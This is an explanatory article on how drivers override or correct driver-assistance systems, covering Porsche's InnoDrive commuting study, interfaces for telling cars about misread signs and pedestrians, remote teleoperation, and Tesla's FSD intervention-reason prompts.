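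Drivers have the least time to correct an unwanted emergency stop. If the car brakes hard for a vehicle parked beside a bend, the driver can typically cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or turning the wheel sharply. But a startled driver may make similar movements when the danger is real, which makes them difficult for the software to interpret.

*Analyzing the override strategy for collision avoidance functions* uses clustering to group recordings by similar behaviour, without labels for the drivers' intentions. From these groups it derives a strategy that would let drivers override unwanted braking 0.5 seconds sooner on average, though this still needs verification.

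Half a second matters because a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 9 km/h in that time, and the driver behind has to react. UNECE uses this rate to define an imminent collision as one that gentler braking can no longer prevent. However, accepting an override sooner may also make it easier to cancel braking by mistake. To judge the proposal, engineers would need to know how many justified emergency stops it would interrupt, as well as how much time it saves in unjustified ones.

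### A week of commutes in a Porsche

Most overrides are far less dramatic. The best evidence on how often and why drivers override the car comes from the commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, in which drivers spoke their reasons into a phone.

The participants worked in Porsche's driver-assistance department, but people who had helped to develop InnoDrive could not take part. Each drove a Cayenne or a 911 to and from work for a week, with InnoDrive on as much as possible, and could intervene at any time. After each intervention they handed control back, tapped the phone on the windscreen and said what they had done, in what situation and why. If they had intervened as a matter of taste, they also said what they would have preferred. The study included only drivers who already knew InnoDrive and the route, because drivers in the pilot runs had been more cautious when either was new to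 them.

The researchers excluded nine of the 26 participants because of technical problems, poor voice notes or failure to follow the instructions. The other 17 made 165 drives and covered 4,334 km in 92.8 hours. About 14% of the distance was on motorways and 26% in towns, with most of the rest on country roads. The researchers matched the voice notes to the cars' data and labelled 3,335 interventions, one every 1.7 minutes on average.

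Drivers with long commutes contributed more interventions than others, so the researchers also calculated the shares with every driver weighted equally:

| Reason | Interventions | Share with equal weight per driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal preference | 1,930 | 53.7% |
| Limits of the system | 802 | 27.7% |
| Wrong vehicle detection | 207 | 7.0% |
| Wrong speed limit from signs or map | 179 | 5.3% |
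| Unintentional, unknown or other | 217 | 6.0% |

The largest group of preferences, about a quarter of all interventions, concerned speed on straight roads. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the driver raised the set speed slightly above the limit. Drivers also adjusted speed in bends, turns and roundabouts (14.4%) and changed when the car began to accelerate or brake for a new limit (about 10%).

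The 17 drivers' habits varied a great deal. Two never raised the set speed above the speed limit, and only three ever lowered it below the limit. Six made more than 80% of the interventions that delayed braking for a lower limit.

Nearly half of the interventions due to the system's limits were braking to give way to other traffic, and a quarter were braking at red lights. Another 11% were reactivations after a long stop, which better detection would not have prevented.

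### How often drivers corrected a wrong reading

Wrong input accounts for 12.3% of interventions with equal weighting. The raw counts are a better measure of how often a driver met it on the road. Drivers made 207 corrections for vehicle detection and 179 for speed limits, a total of 386 over 92.8 hours and 4,334 km. This is one correction about every 14 minutes or 11 km, or a little more than two per commute. For speed limits alone, it is one about every 31 minutes.

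In the thesis, Schwager counts the same data slightly differently and finds that 401 of 3,347 interventions corrected wrong input, which barely changes the rate.

The system probably misclassified more often than drivers corrected it. Some drivers reported letting small or brief deviations pass, and other errors may have gone unnoticed. A few corrections may also have been mistakes by the driver, since the researchers relied on the drivers' explanations. The rate comes from one function on commutes around one office in south-western Germany, and it could be quite different on a motorway where the speed limit rarely changes.

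The four kinds of vehicle-detection error were not equally common:

| What InnoDrive got wrong | Share of vehicle-detection corrections | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not detect the vehicle ahead | 46.6% | Fails to slow down |
| Kept following a vehicle that had turned off or changed lane | 24.0% | Slows for no reason |
| Followed the wrong vehicle, such as a parked car | 22.3% | Slows for no reason |
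| Lost the vehicle ahead too early | 7.2% | Speeds up or fails to slow down |

In just over half of these cases, the car was going too fast for the vehicle in front and the driver had to brake. These are the errors that could end in a collision. In the rest, the car was too slow and the driver accelerated.

Schwager and colleagues' figures on the controls suggest that when drivers corrected a wrong speed limit, the limit was too low in roughly nine cases out of ten, although the researchers do not report the direction of these errors. For the 401 corrections of wrong input, drivers used the accelerator about 221 times, the brake 121 times and the cancel function 8 times. They raised the set speed 48 times and lowered it 3 times. So they slowed the car or took it out of the function's control 132 times. If drivers braked for every vehicle that the system had missed or lost, about 114 of these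 corrections were for vehicles. That leaves about 18 of the 189 speed-limit corrections in which the limit was too high.

InnoDrive may rarely have read a limit as too high, but the Brussels test of Tesla's FSD found many falsely high limits on the display. Drivers have less reason to react to these. In the Porsche study, most drivers often chose to go faster than the limit anyway, so if the car offered them 70 in a 50 zone, some may not have noticed and others may not have minded. A manufacturer that used overrides to find wrong limits would therefore mainly find those that annoy drivers by being too low, and could miss the ones that make cars speed.

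### Interventions and satisfaction

After their week with the car, nine of the 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the function in general, six were neutral and two disagreed. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less.

Schwager and colleagues then checked whether drivers who intervened more were less satisfied. They used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if drivers who intervene more tend to give lower ratings. For interventions per minute, ρ was −0.60 (p = 0.011). Kendall's correlation was also significant. The length of the commute made no difference.

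The published study treated preferences and wrong input together, as interventions within the design domain, and found a significant correlation for the combined group. Schwager's thesis separates them:

| Interventions per minute | Spearman's ρ with satisfaction | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal preference | −0.593 | 0.012 |
| Limits of the system | −0.315 | 0.219 |
| Wrong input | −0.005 | 0.984 |

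The correlation with preferences is clear, while the one with wrong input is practically zero. This doesn't show that misclassifications don't bother drivers, because with only 17 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Corrections of wrong input were also much rarer than adjustments to taste, so each driver's rate is based on fewer events.

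The correlation also doesn't show that interventions cause dissatisfaction. Drivers who dislike the function's style may intervene more for that reason, and some drivers may be prone to both intervening and being dissatisfied. Having to record a voice note for every intervention could also have added to the irritation. Schwager suggests that drivers are more forgiving of situations that the function was never designed for, and these drivers, who worked on driver assistance at Porsche, knew those situations better than most customers would.

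### Guessing the reasons from recordings

Other researchers have studied many more kilometres of driving but did not question the drivers. Their data come from a long-running project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that equips privately driven and loaned cars with cameras and data loggers.

For *Takeover Context Matters* (2023), Yang, McKerral and colleagues extracted 739 takeovers from this collection. Eight men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system for motorways, made 214 of them, and eight men driving Teslas with Autopilot made 525. The researchers described each takeover by what the car did in the next ten seconds, such as how much it slowed and how far the wheel turned. A clustering program then started with every takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups. The researchers inspected the resulting tree of merges and settled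 on four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot.

| Group | Takeovers | Typical situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 467 | Motorway speed, little change in speed or direction |
| Braking | 171 | Motorway speed, often before an exit or slow traffic |
| Accelerating | 54 | Around 40 km/h, close behind another vehicle |
| Evasive | 32 | 20 to 30 km/h, braking and steering |
| Swerve to the right | 14 | About 22 km/h, Autopilot only |

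The groups are a good guide to how people take over. Super Cruise drivers who braked, for example, reached the next exit or smaller road after 14.5 seconds on average, compared with 30.1 seconds after a normal takeover, so many were probably just leaving the motorway.

But none of the groups is for wrong readings, and it would be hard to create one from the recordings. In the ten seconds before drivers accelerated out of Super Cruise, the system had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers were responding to unwanted braking. This may well be true, but the system could have braked for the wrong vehicle, which would be a misclassification, or braked for the right one more than the driver liked. A spoken explanation from the driver would have shown which had happened.

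An earlier study by Gershon and colleagues (2021), which Schwager summarises, sorted takeovers by the kind of decision behind them. It covered 14 Super Cruise drivers for a month each and analysed 428 cases in which the automation switched off completely. Drivers started 399 of these, and two people labelled each one. They classed 31.6% as strategic (part of the route, such as leaving the motorway), 11.8% as manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and 56.4% as control (an immediate reaction to something on the road). The control category would include reactions to potholes as well as to vehicles the system missed.

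Gershon and colleagues left out most overtaking and merging, because these usually only returned the car from Super Cruise to adaptive cruise control. Yang and colleagues included only cases with at least ten seconds of assistance followed by at least ten seconds of manual driving, so their data would not include a driver's four-second press of the accelerator to override a false speed limit of 50.

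This helps explain why the takeovers that Yang and colleagues analysed come to about one per 55 minutes of driving for both systems, while the Porsche drivers intervened every 1.7 minutes. Nearly all of the Super Cruise takeovers happened on motorways and other main highways, whereas InnoDrive drivers had to deal with roundabouts, villages and red lights. The InnoDrive study also counted even a small change in the set speed as an intervention. These differences make the two rates a poor guide to which car needs more correcting.

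The small study with voice notes is more useful for finding misclassifications than the larger studies without them. But it is hard to repeat with thousands of customers, so Schwager later trained software to sort interventions automatically.

### The same 50 tomorrow

The commercial version of InnoDrive doesn't learn from overrides. If it misreads a junction that someone passes on 220 working days a year, that driver will have to make the same correction 220 times, and so will every other driver with the system who passes it as often.

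One of the Porsche commuters said that correcting the system sometimes felt futile because it carried on in the same way afterwards. Another, who had an especially long commute, grew tired of intervening and eventually accepted what the car did. In the data, such a driver looks the same as one who has become happier with the function. A manufacturer that measures success by the number of interventions would need to ask drivers, or check the system's readings against the road, to tell the two apart.

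A car could store where the driver overrode it and use this later, as Schwager's prototype does, but EU law restricts this for ISA. To protect drivers' privacy, the Commission's regulation prohibits the system from continuously recording, or from keeping or transmitting, data on specific incidents of speeding, except where its required functions or other vehicle-approval rules need them. In the car's data, overriding the false 50 limit looks like speeding, so the regulation also restricts the record that would reveal the error.

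For two years from July 2024, manufacturers had to tell approval authorities the share of driving time or distance for which intelligent speed assistance was switched on, and the shares for which drivers observed or overrode the limit it perceived. The authorities sent combined figures to the European Commission every six months. These figures can show that drivers often override a particular system, but they don't include locations or reasons, so no one can use them to find the signs it misreads.

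## Telling the car what it has misread

An override leaves the false speed limit of 50 at the junction in place, but relabelling would correct it. The driver would tell the car that the sign belongs to the side road, and cruise control would go back to 80.

Most interfaces that let people tell the car what it has misread are research prototypes. Researchers have tested them mainly in driving simulators and designed most for Level 3 and above, where the driver may be looking at something else. When such a car can't identify an object, it would normally hand control back, and drivers who have just taken over tend to steer less steadily. Quickly asking the driver about the object could avoid the handover. At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, so a question on a screen is less useful and draws their eyes away.

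### A picture of the sign on the centre screen

In *CooperationCaptcha*, Walch, Colley and Weber (2019) borrowed the idea from captchas, the tests in which website visitors prove that they are human by identifying objects in pictures. When the system can't classify a sign, it beeps, slows the car and shows a picture of the sign on the centre screen. In one version, the driver taps a microphone button and says what the sign is. In the other, the driver taps one of several candidate signs or a button marked "other / irrelevant". The second version needs better software, because the system has to narrow down the candidates first, for example by colour and shape.

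Twenty-eight people tried both versions in a simulator that showed a film of a real drive through small towns and countryside. With each version, they got questions about eight objects, roughly ten seconds before the car would reach each one. Three of the eight mattered for driving. Between questions, they played a game like Tetris on a phone. An experimenter stood in for the speech recognition software.

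Participants took 4.0 seconds on average to choose a sign and 5.4 to speak. With speech, pressing the microphone button alone took 3.2 seconds, and the longest answer then lasted almost seven seconds. The averages exclude cases in which the participant hadn't pressed anything after seven seconds, so they somewhat understate the time needed. Participants rated both versions as fairly low in workload and high in usability, with no significant differences.

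With the candidate signs, participants labelled 87.5% of the objects correctly. The spoken answers were harder to score. Some people said only "sign", which is true but doesn't help the car decide what to do. Others said only that the object was irrelevant, which is enough if they are right.

Afterwards, 25 of the 28 said they had barely looked at the road scene, or hadn't looked at all, even when the system asked for help. They had relied on the picture. This may explain some of their mistakes, because they did poorly when the answer depended on where an object stood or on whether a traffic light was blinking, which a still picture can't show. They also struggled with unfamiliar signs and signs that looked alike.

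The false 50 would be a hard case for this interface. The picture would show a legible 50, and a driver who looked only at the screen would probably tap 50. That would correctly label the sign, but the limit doesn't apply to the road the car is on, and the car would now slow down with the driver's confirmation. Walch and colleagues recommend live video instead of a still picture, which would help if it showed enough of the side road. They also recommend separate buttons for "irrelevant" and "other", because the car can ignore an irrelevant object but may have to respond to one that is missing from the list. For the 50 at the junction, the correct button would be "irrelevant".

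### Naming the sign or choosing what to do

Some participants had told the car what to do rather than what the sign was. In *ORIAS*, Colley, Askari and colleagues (2021) turned this into a second kind of interface and compared it with one for identifying the sign. Twenty people aged 21 to 29 drove twice through a simulated German town, past the same eight signs that the car could not identify. On one drive they selected the sign, and on the other they selected an action, such as driving at 20 km/h or ignoring the sign. They could tap or speak, and a live view of the road stayed on the screen.

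| Average result | Naming the sign | Choosing the action | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 6.75 | 4.50 | < 0.001 |
| Correct answers, also accepting "irrelevant" or "ignore" | 7.30 | 6.80 | 0.04 |
| Overall workload (20-point scale) | 5.73 | 7.45 | 0.055 |
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 7.25 | 10.35 | 0.048 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 82.5 | 72.9 | 0.02 |
| Trust rating | 4.36 | 3.75 | 0.02 |
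| Time to answer | 5.9 s | 6.4 s | Not significant |

The second row is the fairer measure of correctness. One of the signs, for example, was not meant for cars, so a driver who told the car to ignore it had made no mistake. Scored this way, naming was ahead by only half an answer out of eight. The differences in mental demand, usability and trust were larger.

Colley and colleagues explain the result with a standard theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive something, then understand it, then predict what will happen. Naming a sign mostly requires the first step, while choosing an action requires all three. Naming also shows the driver which signs the software is considering, whereas "drive 20" could be a response to a speed limit or to a warning about children. One participant liked helping only with recognition and not with the decision. Naming also seems to come naturally.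 When the researchers later asked participants what command they would give for each sign, 51 of the 160 answers just described the sign.

Participants did feel more in control when they chose the car's action, and for some problems asking for an action works better than asking what the object is. They chose an action faster than they identified the object when it was a yellow sign that was obviously not for cars but closely resembled several others. Drivers can ignore such a sign without working out exactly which one it is. They can also choose one action to deal with several unknown objects at once, or with a pedestrian whose intentions are unclear, since identifying a pedestrian doesn't establish whether the car should stop.

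However, choosing an action is closer to an override than to relabelling. If the driver tells the car to slow to 20, it slows down, but the command doesn't identify the sign. Only naming the sign produces a label that engineers could later use to retrain the software.

To guard against bad answers, the system asks for more detail if the driver says only "sign", and it checks whether an answer is plausible. For example, it would question a 100 km/h limit in a town. If the driver doesn't answer, the car slows to a stop at the object and asks them to take over. Participants took over in only 4 of 320 cases, but there was no other traffic. One participant said a car approaching from behind would make the choice more stressful.

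### How long the driver has to answer

Colley and colleagues worked out how much time the driver would have in town. They assumed that the car detects the unknown object 100 m ahead and must be able to stop before it, braking gently at 2.5 m/s². The braking distance is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 39 m and 5.6 seconds to stop. It can cover the other 61 m at a constant speed, which takes 4.4 seconds. The driver therefore has ten seconds in total, and the car slows down during the last 5.6.

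At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), braking alone takes 154 m and 11.1 seconds. To stop at the sign, the car would have to start braking 54 m before it could detect it. If it braked as soon as it detected the sign, it would pass the sign 4.5 seconds later at 59 km/h.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time before braking, with 100 m of range | Range needed for 5.9 s before braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 39 m | 4.4 s | about 120 m |
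| 80 km/h | 99 m | less than 0.1 s | about 230 m |
| 100 km/h | 154 m | None | about 320 m |

The last column uses the average time participants took to name a sign. Even at 50 km/h, the average driver needs slightly more than 100 m to answer before the car begins to brake.

At 80 km/h, the speed on the example road, the car would have to brake as soon as it detected the sign. If the driver took 5.9 seconds to answer, the car would have slowed to about 27 km/h by then, which is slower than the false 50 km/h limit that the question was meant to prevent.

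Drivers would have more time if the car could identify signs from farther away. Colley and colleagues cite a claim by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, that its cars can identify stop signs from more than 500 m away. That would leave 12 seconds before braking even at 100 km/h, but only on a road with a clear view. The researchers chose 100 m because buildings and bends block the view in old towns. Drivers would also have more time if the car only had to find out whether the limit is 50 or 80 km/h, because it wouldn't need to be able to stop. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h takes 60 m, which leaves 1.8 seconds before braking, still less than half the time people needed to choose a sign in the 2019 study.

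### Clearing a false alarm

Recognition software can be set to miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, chose the cautious setting and had the driver clear the false alarms. When the system can't determine whether a pedestrian will cross, the car prepares to stop as if they will. If the driver does nothing, they lose some time but the car stays safe.

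The researchers tested this with 18 people in a simulator at 40 to 50 km/h. Participants played Tetris on a phone until an alarm sounded, six seconds before the car would start braking. A pedestrian ahead was either about to cross or standing beside a parked car, facing away or looking at a phone. If the pedestrian was not going to cross, the participant had to stop the car from braking in one of four ways: pressing the accelerator without a screen, pressing it with a screen that showed what the software had detected, pressing a button on the steering wheel, or touching the pedestrian on the screen. The button and the touch changed the pedestrian's classification from "cross" to "not cross".

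| Method | Correct outcomes | Failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian | Average preference (1 = best, 4 = worst) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator, no screen | 89% | 4 of 54 | 3.50 |
| Accelerator, with screen | 87% | 6 of 54 | 3.06 |
| Steering wheel button | 79% | 8 of 53 | 1.61 |
| Touching the pedestrian | 91% | 4 of 53 | 1.83 |

Touching the pedestrian was hardly more accurate than pressing the accelerator, but it kept the speed steadier and lowered the driver's workload. The button was the most popular method and the least accurate, so a manufacturer that asks drivers which interface they like could choose the wrong one. Kuribayashi and colleagues think the button divided drivers' attention, because drivers looked at the pedestrian in one place and pressed in another.

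Even with the best method, the car failed to stop for about one crossing pedestrian in 13. The researchers intend a separate short-range system to brake when a driver wrongly dismisses a hazard, but they did not include it in the experiment. Some participants found it hard to judge what the simulated pedestrians were about to do.

On the cautious setting, the car would follow the lower of two conflicting speed limits until the driver clears the lower one. The false 50 would still slow the car at first, but the driver could remove it with a single touch.

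### Pointing out a danger by looking at it

Researchers at the Honda Research Institute Europe built an interface for the opposite problem, in which the driver sees a danger that the software has not predicted. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a truck in a motorway lane that is about to end. The software predicts that the truck will go straight on, because the situation matches none of its models of vehicles cutting in, but the driver can see that the truck will have to move over.

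The driver looks at the truck and presses a button. An eye tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the system selects the vehicle at the smallest angle from that direction. The line of sight doesn't have to hit the vehicle, because a tiny tracking error would make it miss a distant one. The system then sets the probability that the truck will change lanes to 1.0 and keeps it there until the truck has moved over or the car has passed it. The planning software still decides whether to slow down or change lanes.

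Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Eyes*, replaced the button with a double tap on the steering wheel and tested the system with 15 people on simulated motorways. Each person drove once with the gaze input, between two drives without it. The car came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead an average of 4.8 times with the input and 7.0 times without it.

But only 48.7% of the inputs changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, because the other vehicle was fast enough or far enough away. At other times the software's rules prevented a change. For example, it ignored vehicles more than 100 m ahead and would not predict a lane change before the road markings allowed one. Eleven of the 15 participants said that the car's behaviour after an input was sometimes unclear, and nine found it annoying or confusing when nothing seemed to happen. Their ratings of trust and of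 the overall experience did not improve significantly. An interface like this needs to explain why the car is not responding, or drivers may conclude that it ignored them.

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the driver is adding a hazard or removing one. Wrongly marking a truck as about to cut in may make the car brake or change lanes for no reason, while a driver who wrongly tells the car that a pedestrian is not a hazard may cause it to hit them. Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that their kind of input cannot compromise safety because the rest of the system keeps working as before. This slightly overstates the case, because needless braking on a busy motorway is also a risk, but adding a hazard is clearly the safer correction.

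None of these interfaces lets the driver report a vehicle that the software has missed. The gaze input can attach the prediction only to a detected vehicle, and Colley and colleagues limit their system to objects that the car has detected but can't classify. Missed vehicles were the most common detection error in the Porsche commuting study, and the driver still has to use the brake to deal with them.

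### Correcting the car from an office

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct it, so a remote operator may have to. In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, Feiler and Diermeyer proposed letting the operator edit what the car has detected. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works. The car sends the operator its list of objects and a map of occupied and free space, which the operator sees in a 3D view with the camera video laid over it. If the car has stopped for something harmless, the operator draws a polygon around it with the mouse and marks the area as free. The car then drives on by itself. The survey also mentions a video in which Zoox, a robotaxi company, demonstrates the idea in San Francisco.

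In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to compare editing the car's perception with five other forms of remote help, ranging from steering the car directly to choosing one of several suggested paths. The experts watched videos of five situations in which a car had got stuck. On average, they ranked editing the car's perception best for speed, mental demand and coping with a poor network connection. They ranked it last for controllability, partly because an operator generally can't change a decision after sending it.

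The rankings also varied with the situation. Editing came first when the car had stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, and first or joint first when a badly parked vehicle was in the way. It came last at roadworks that were missing from the map and at a left turn across busy traffic. Half of the experts thought editing couldn't solve the left turn at all, because it was unclear what the operator should edit. Relabelling helps only when the trouble comes from a wrong or missing label. These rankings are expert opinions, not measurements of operators at work. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026), in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*, have since extended the idea and built a proof of concept.

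Waymo already uses human answers of this kind on public roads, and they can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

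The car had acted correctly until a person gave it the wrong label. The preliminary report doesn't explain the assistant's mistake, but it notes that four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant answered. A system that accepts human labels needs a way to check them, such as asking a second person before driving past a possible school bus.

### Errors the car is sure about

A car that asks for help has to detect that it needs help. The simulator studies in which the car asked measured how well people answer questions, but not whether real software would ask the right ones, because the researchers decided in advance which objects would prompt a question. Kuribayashi and colleagues, for instance, gave the ambiguous pedestrians a recognition likelihood below 1 and every other object a likelihood of exactly 1.

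Colley and colleagues acknowledge that their system works only in a car that can detect when it has failed to classify something. They consider this realistic because recognition software commonly estimates its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues object that such software often reports high confidence when it is wrong. They cite adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an object or image so that software misreads it.

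Even accurate confidence estimates would leave some errors undetected. Suppose a car reads 950 signs with 99% confidence and 50 with 60%, and both figures are accurate. It will misread about 10 signs in the first group and 20 in the second. If it asks the driver only about the second group, it will miss about a third of its errors. To catch the other 10, it would have to ask 950 more questions, nearly all of them about signs it had read correctly.

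The false 50 at the junction would probably not trigger a question, because a confidence score for the number doesn't indicate which road the sign applies to.

A better trigger at the junction would be the disagreement between the camera's 50 and the map's 80. But if the car asked the driver whenever the two differed, it would also ask at roadworks and wherever a limit had changed since the last map update, which could be often in cars that get new maps only every year and a half. The car could also ask when the speed limit it is using changes suddenly without a sign. In the Brussels test, Tesla's FSD replaced a 30 it had just read with a 50 although it had passed no other sign, and it could have asked the driver then which was right.

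The alternative is to let the driver start the correction, as Honda's gaze input does. This works even when the software is confident in its misreading, but the driver has to notice the error, and someone who is playing Tetris until the car beeps will miss it.

Drivers can already start some corrections themselves, through the country setting in ISA systems or by reporting wrong speed limits in several navigation products. On the Saphe T, a small add-on device, the driver holds a finger on the displayed limit until a question mark appears, then enters the correct value in a phone app, according to Saphe's *The speed limit is incorrect what should I do*. TomTom's *Types of map change* describes a similar report through a menu on the map. Teletrac Navman's *Report incorrect speed limits* explains that drivers using its navigation unit can tap "Wrong speed limit" to send the location to the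 map provider, HERE, which releases updates every three months. Tesla instead asks drivers to choose from a menu of reasons for taking over.

Reporting a map error can get the map fixed in time for a later trip, but it wouldn't help at the junction, where the map is already right. There, the driver would need a way to tell the car that the sign doesn't apply to the main road.

Microsoft's *Pattern 9A*, part of the company's design guidance for AI products, describes a suitable control. When software puts something in the wrong one of a few categories, the user should be able to move it to the right one, as with an email wrongly marked as spam. At the junction, the two categories could be "applies to this road" and "doesn't apply". The guidance warns that users may not know that they can make a correction, how to make it, or what the options mean, and that correcting an AI system while driving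 might be inefficient, dangerous or disruptive. At 80 km/h, a driver who spends four seconds choosing from a screen travels almost 90 m.

Microsoft adds that correcting a system repeatedly can be more work for users than doing the task themselves, and advises designers to make the system learn from corrections or let users turn the feature off. A driver who had to correct the same 50 speed-limit reading on every commute would be better off pressing the accelerator, which they can do without looking away from the road.

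## Finding out why the driver stepped in

The car's data looks much the same whether a driver presses the accelerator to correct the false 50 limit, to enjoy the speed or to overtake a tractor.

The voice notes from the Porsche commuting study give an idea of how likely each explanation is. Schwager lists the controls that drivers used for each reason. Turned round, the same figures give the likely reasons behind each control:

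| What the driver did | Interventions | Preference | Outside the design domain | Wrong input | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressed the accelerator | 1,457 | 64% | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| Pressed the brake | 915 | 16% | 63% | 13% | 8% |
| Raised the set speed | 796 | 91% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

A press on the accelerator therefore has about a 15% chance of correcting wrong input, only slightly higher than the 12% for all interventions. Nearly half of those corrections concerned the vehicle the car was following. Just 118 of the 1,457 accelerator interventions (8%) corrected a speed limit or a give-way sign that existed only in the map.

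To better understand why a driver stepped in, a manufacturer can ask the driver, as Tesla has done with its customers, or try to work out the reason from the rest of the car's data, an approach Schwager has tried.

### Tesla's question after a takeover

Tesla began collecting spoken explanations in 2023, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. When a driver took over from FSD, a small card asked what had happened and invited them to press the voice button to send an anonymous message. If the driver ignored the card, it disappeared after a few seconds. For most testers, these notes replaced a button that sent Tesla a snapshot of the drive. In *FSD Beta v11*, Not Tesla App expected Tesla to keep collecting the same camera video and vehicle data with each note.

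In late April 2026, with FSD v14.3.2, Tesla made an answer compulsory by keeping the prompt on the screen until the driver chose one of four reasons or recorded a voice note. Electrek reports that Tesla did not announce the change and added a line about it to the release notes afterwards. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* reproduces that line, which is worded as a request to help Tesla by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen".

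Tesla then changed the menu several times within weeks:

| Version | Reasons on offer |
| --- | --- |
| First, late April | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other |
| A few days later | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Navigation |
| Software 2026.2.9.10, around 1 May | Preference, Discomfort, Critical, Navigation |
| By June | Parking, Navigation, Critical, Other |

"Navigation" replaced "Other" because owners had no good way to report a wrong route. The early menus also covered so much of the screen that drivers could not reach the map or the climate controls. The version from around 1 May was smaller and sat lower on the screen. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who liked being able to answer it later. Answering later is safer, but the driver has to remember what happened.

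Owners mainly complained that the prompt was distracting. It appeared right after a takeover, which is often when the driver most needs to watch the road, and it stayed on the screen after the car had parked. Some drivers learned to clear it without looking by pressing the microphone button on the steering wheel twice, which sent Tesla an empty voice note.

In June, Tesla blocked this shortcut. Infobae (2026) reports that a 15-second countdown started with each recording, and the driver could not stop it until it reached 12. This three-second wait made it quicker to tap a reason on the screen than to record one, so the change pushed drivers away from the only method that let them keep their eyes on the road.

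Tesla removed the menu in November with version 15. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) says it is unclear whether Tesla was responding to the complaints or no longer needed the answers. Its writer guesses that Tesla can now determine the cause by itself. Most owners did not have version 15 yet, because Tesla planned the wide release for December, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

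### What the answers were worth

Tesla did learn something from the menu. According to Infobae, Elon Musk said that parking problems were the most common reason for taking over, and announced that FSD would learn where owners like to park at places they often visit. The version 15 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list a parking feature that uses each driver's own history.

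But a reason drivers often give for taking over doesn't necessarily point to a common fault. Nearly every trip ends with parking, so parking produces many takeovers even if only a small share of drivers are unhappy with how the system does it. Some drivers who take over aren't unhappy with it. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes how its writer took over to reverse into a space near a charger, which FSD could not yet do on request, and usually chose "Preference" as the reason. Tesla therefore received a complaint about the driving when the writer had none.

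Other answers had no connection with the takeover. Several owners told Electrek's reporter that they tapped a random reason because none of the four fitted, and Teslarati reports that many chose "Critical" every time out of annoyance. Random answers distort the rarest category most. Suppose 2% of takeovers are critical and one driver in five taps one of the four buttons at random. Drivers then mark 5% of all takeovers "Critical" at random and 1.6% honestly, so about three quarters of the "Critical" reports are false. A very common reason, such as parking, would still stand out.

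This matters for Tesla's main claim about version 15, that it improves "the critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* points out that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or said what it compared. Tesla may well have used another measure, but if it counted the drivers' own answers, annoyed owners would have inflated the figure for version 14, and removing the menu would have lowered the figure for version 15.

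The menu was poorly designed for misread signs because no version offered "wrong speed limit" as a reason. A driver correcting the false 50 in early May would have had to call it a preference, a discomfort, a navigation problem or a critical event. In June the driver would probably have chosen "Other", and in either month only a voice note could have explained the actual reason.

Schwager used voice notes for this reason, and because speaking distracts drivers less than a complicated touchscreen. Schwager then translated the notes into 164 combinations of labels, grouped those into 55 intentions, such as driving faster through a roundabout, and grouped the intentions into a few main reasons. Tesla, by contrast, had to choose its four categories before seeing the answers, which helps explain why it kept changing them.

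Spoken explanations have problems too. In a one-week study among Porsche staff, five of the 22 drivers whose equipment worked left notes too poor to use or did not follow the instructions. Customers who have to explain every takeover for as long as they own the car are likely to be less careful.

### Sorting the presses by software

Schwager trained software to predict from the car's data why each driver stepped in, so that the notes would not be needed. Schwager used the labelled commutes both to train the software and to test it.

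The software had to sort only pedal presses. Schwager treated all changes to the set speed as useful feedback, because drivers never used them for situations outside the design domain. Repeated presses counted separately, so a driver who tapped the accelerator three times in one roundabout contributed three examples. Removing unintentional presses and those without a usable explanation left 3,195. Merging classes that were tiny or nearly identical reduced the number of classes from 48 to 29.

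For each press, the software received 20 signals, including the car's speed, the set speed, both pedals, the state of InnoDrive, the speed limits from the camera and the map, the curvature of the road, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Other signals gave the distance to the nearest roundabout, turn, traffic light or change of speed limit, up to 100 metres. These distances worked much better than a marker that switched on only as the car entered a roundabout, presumably because they also describe what is ahead.

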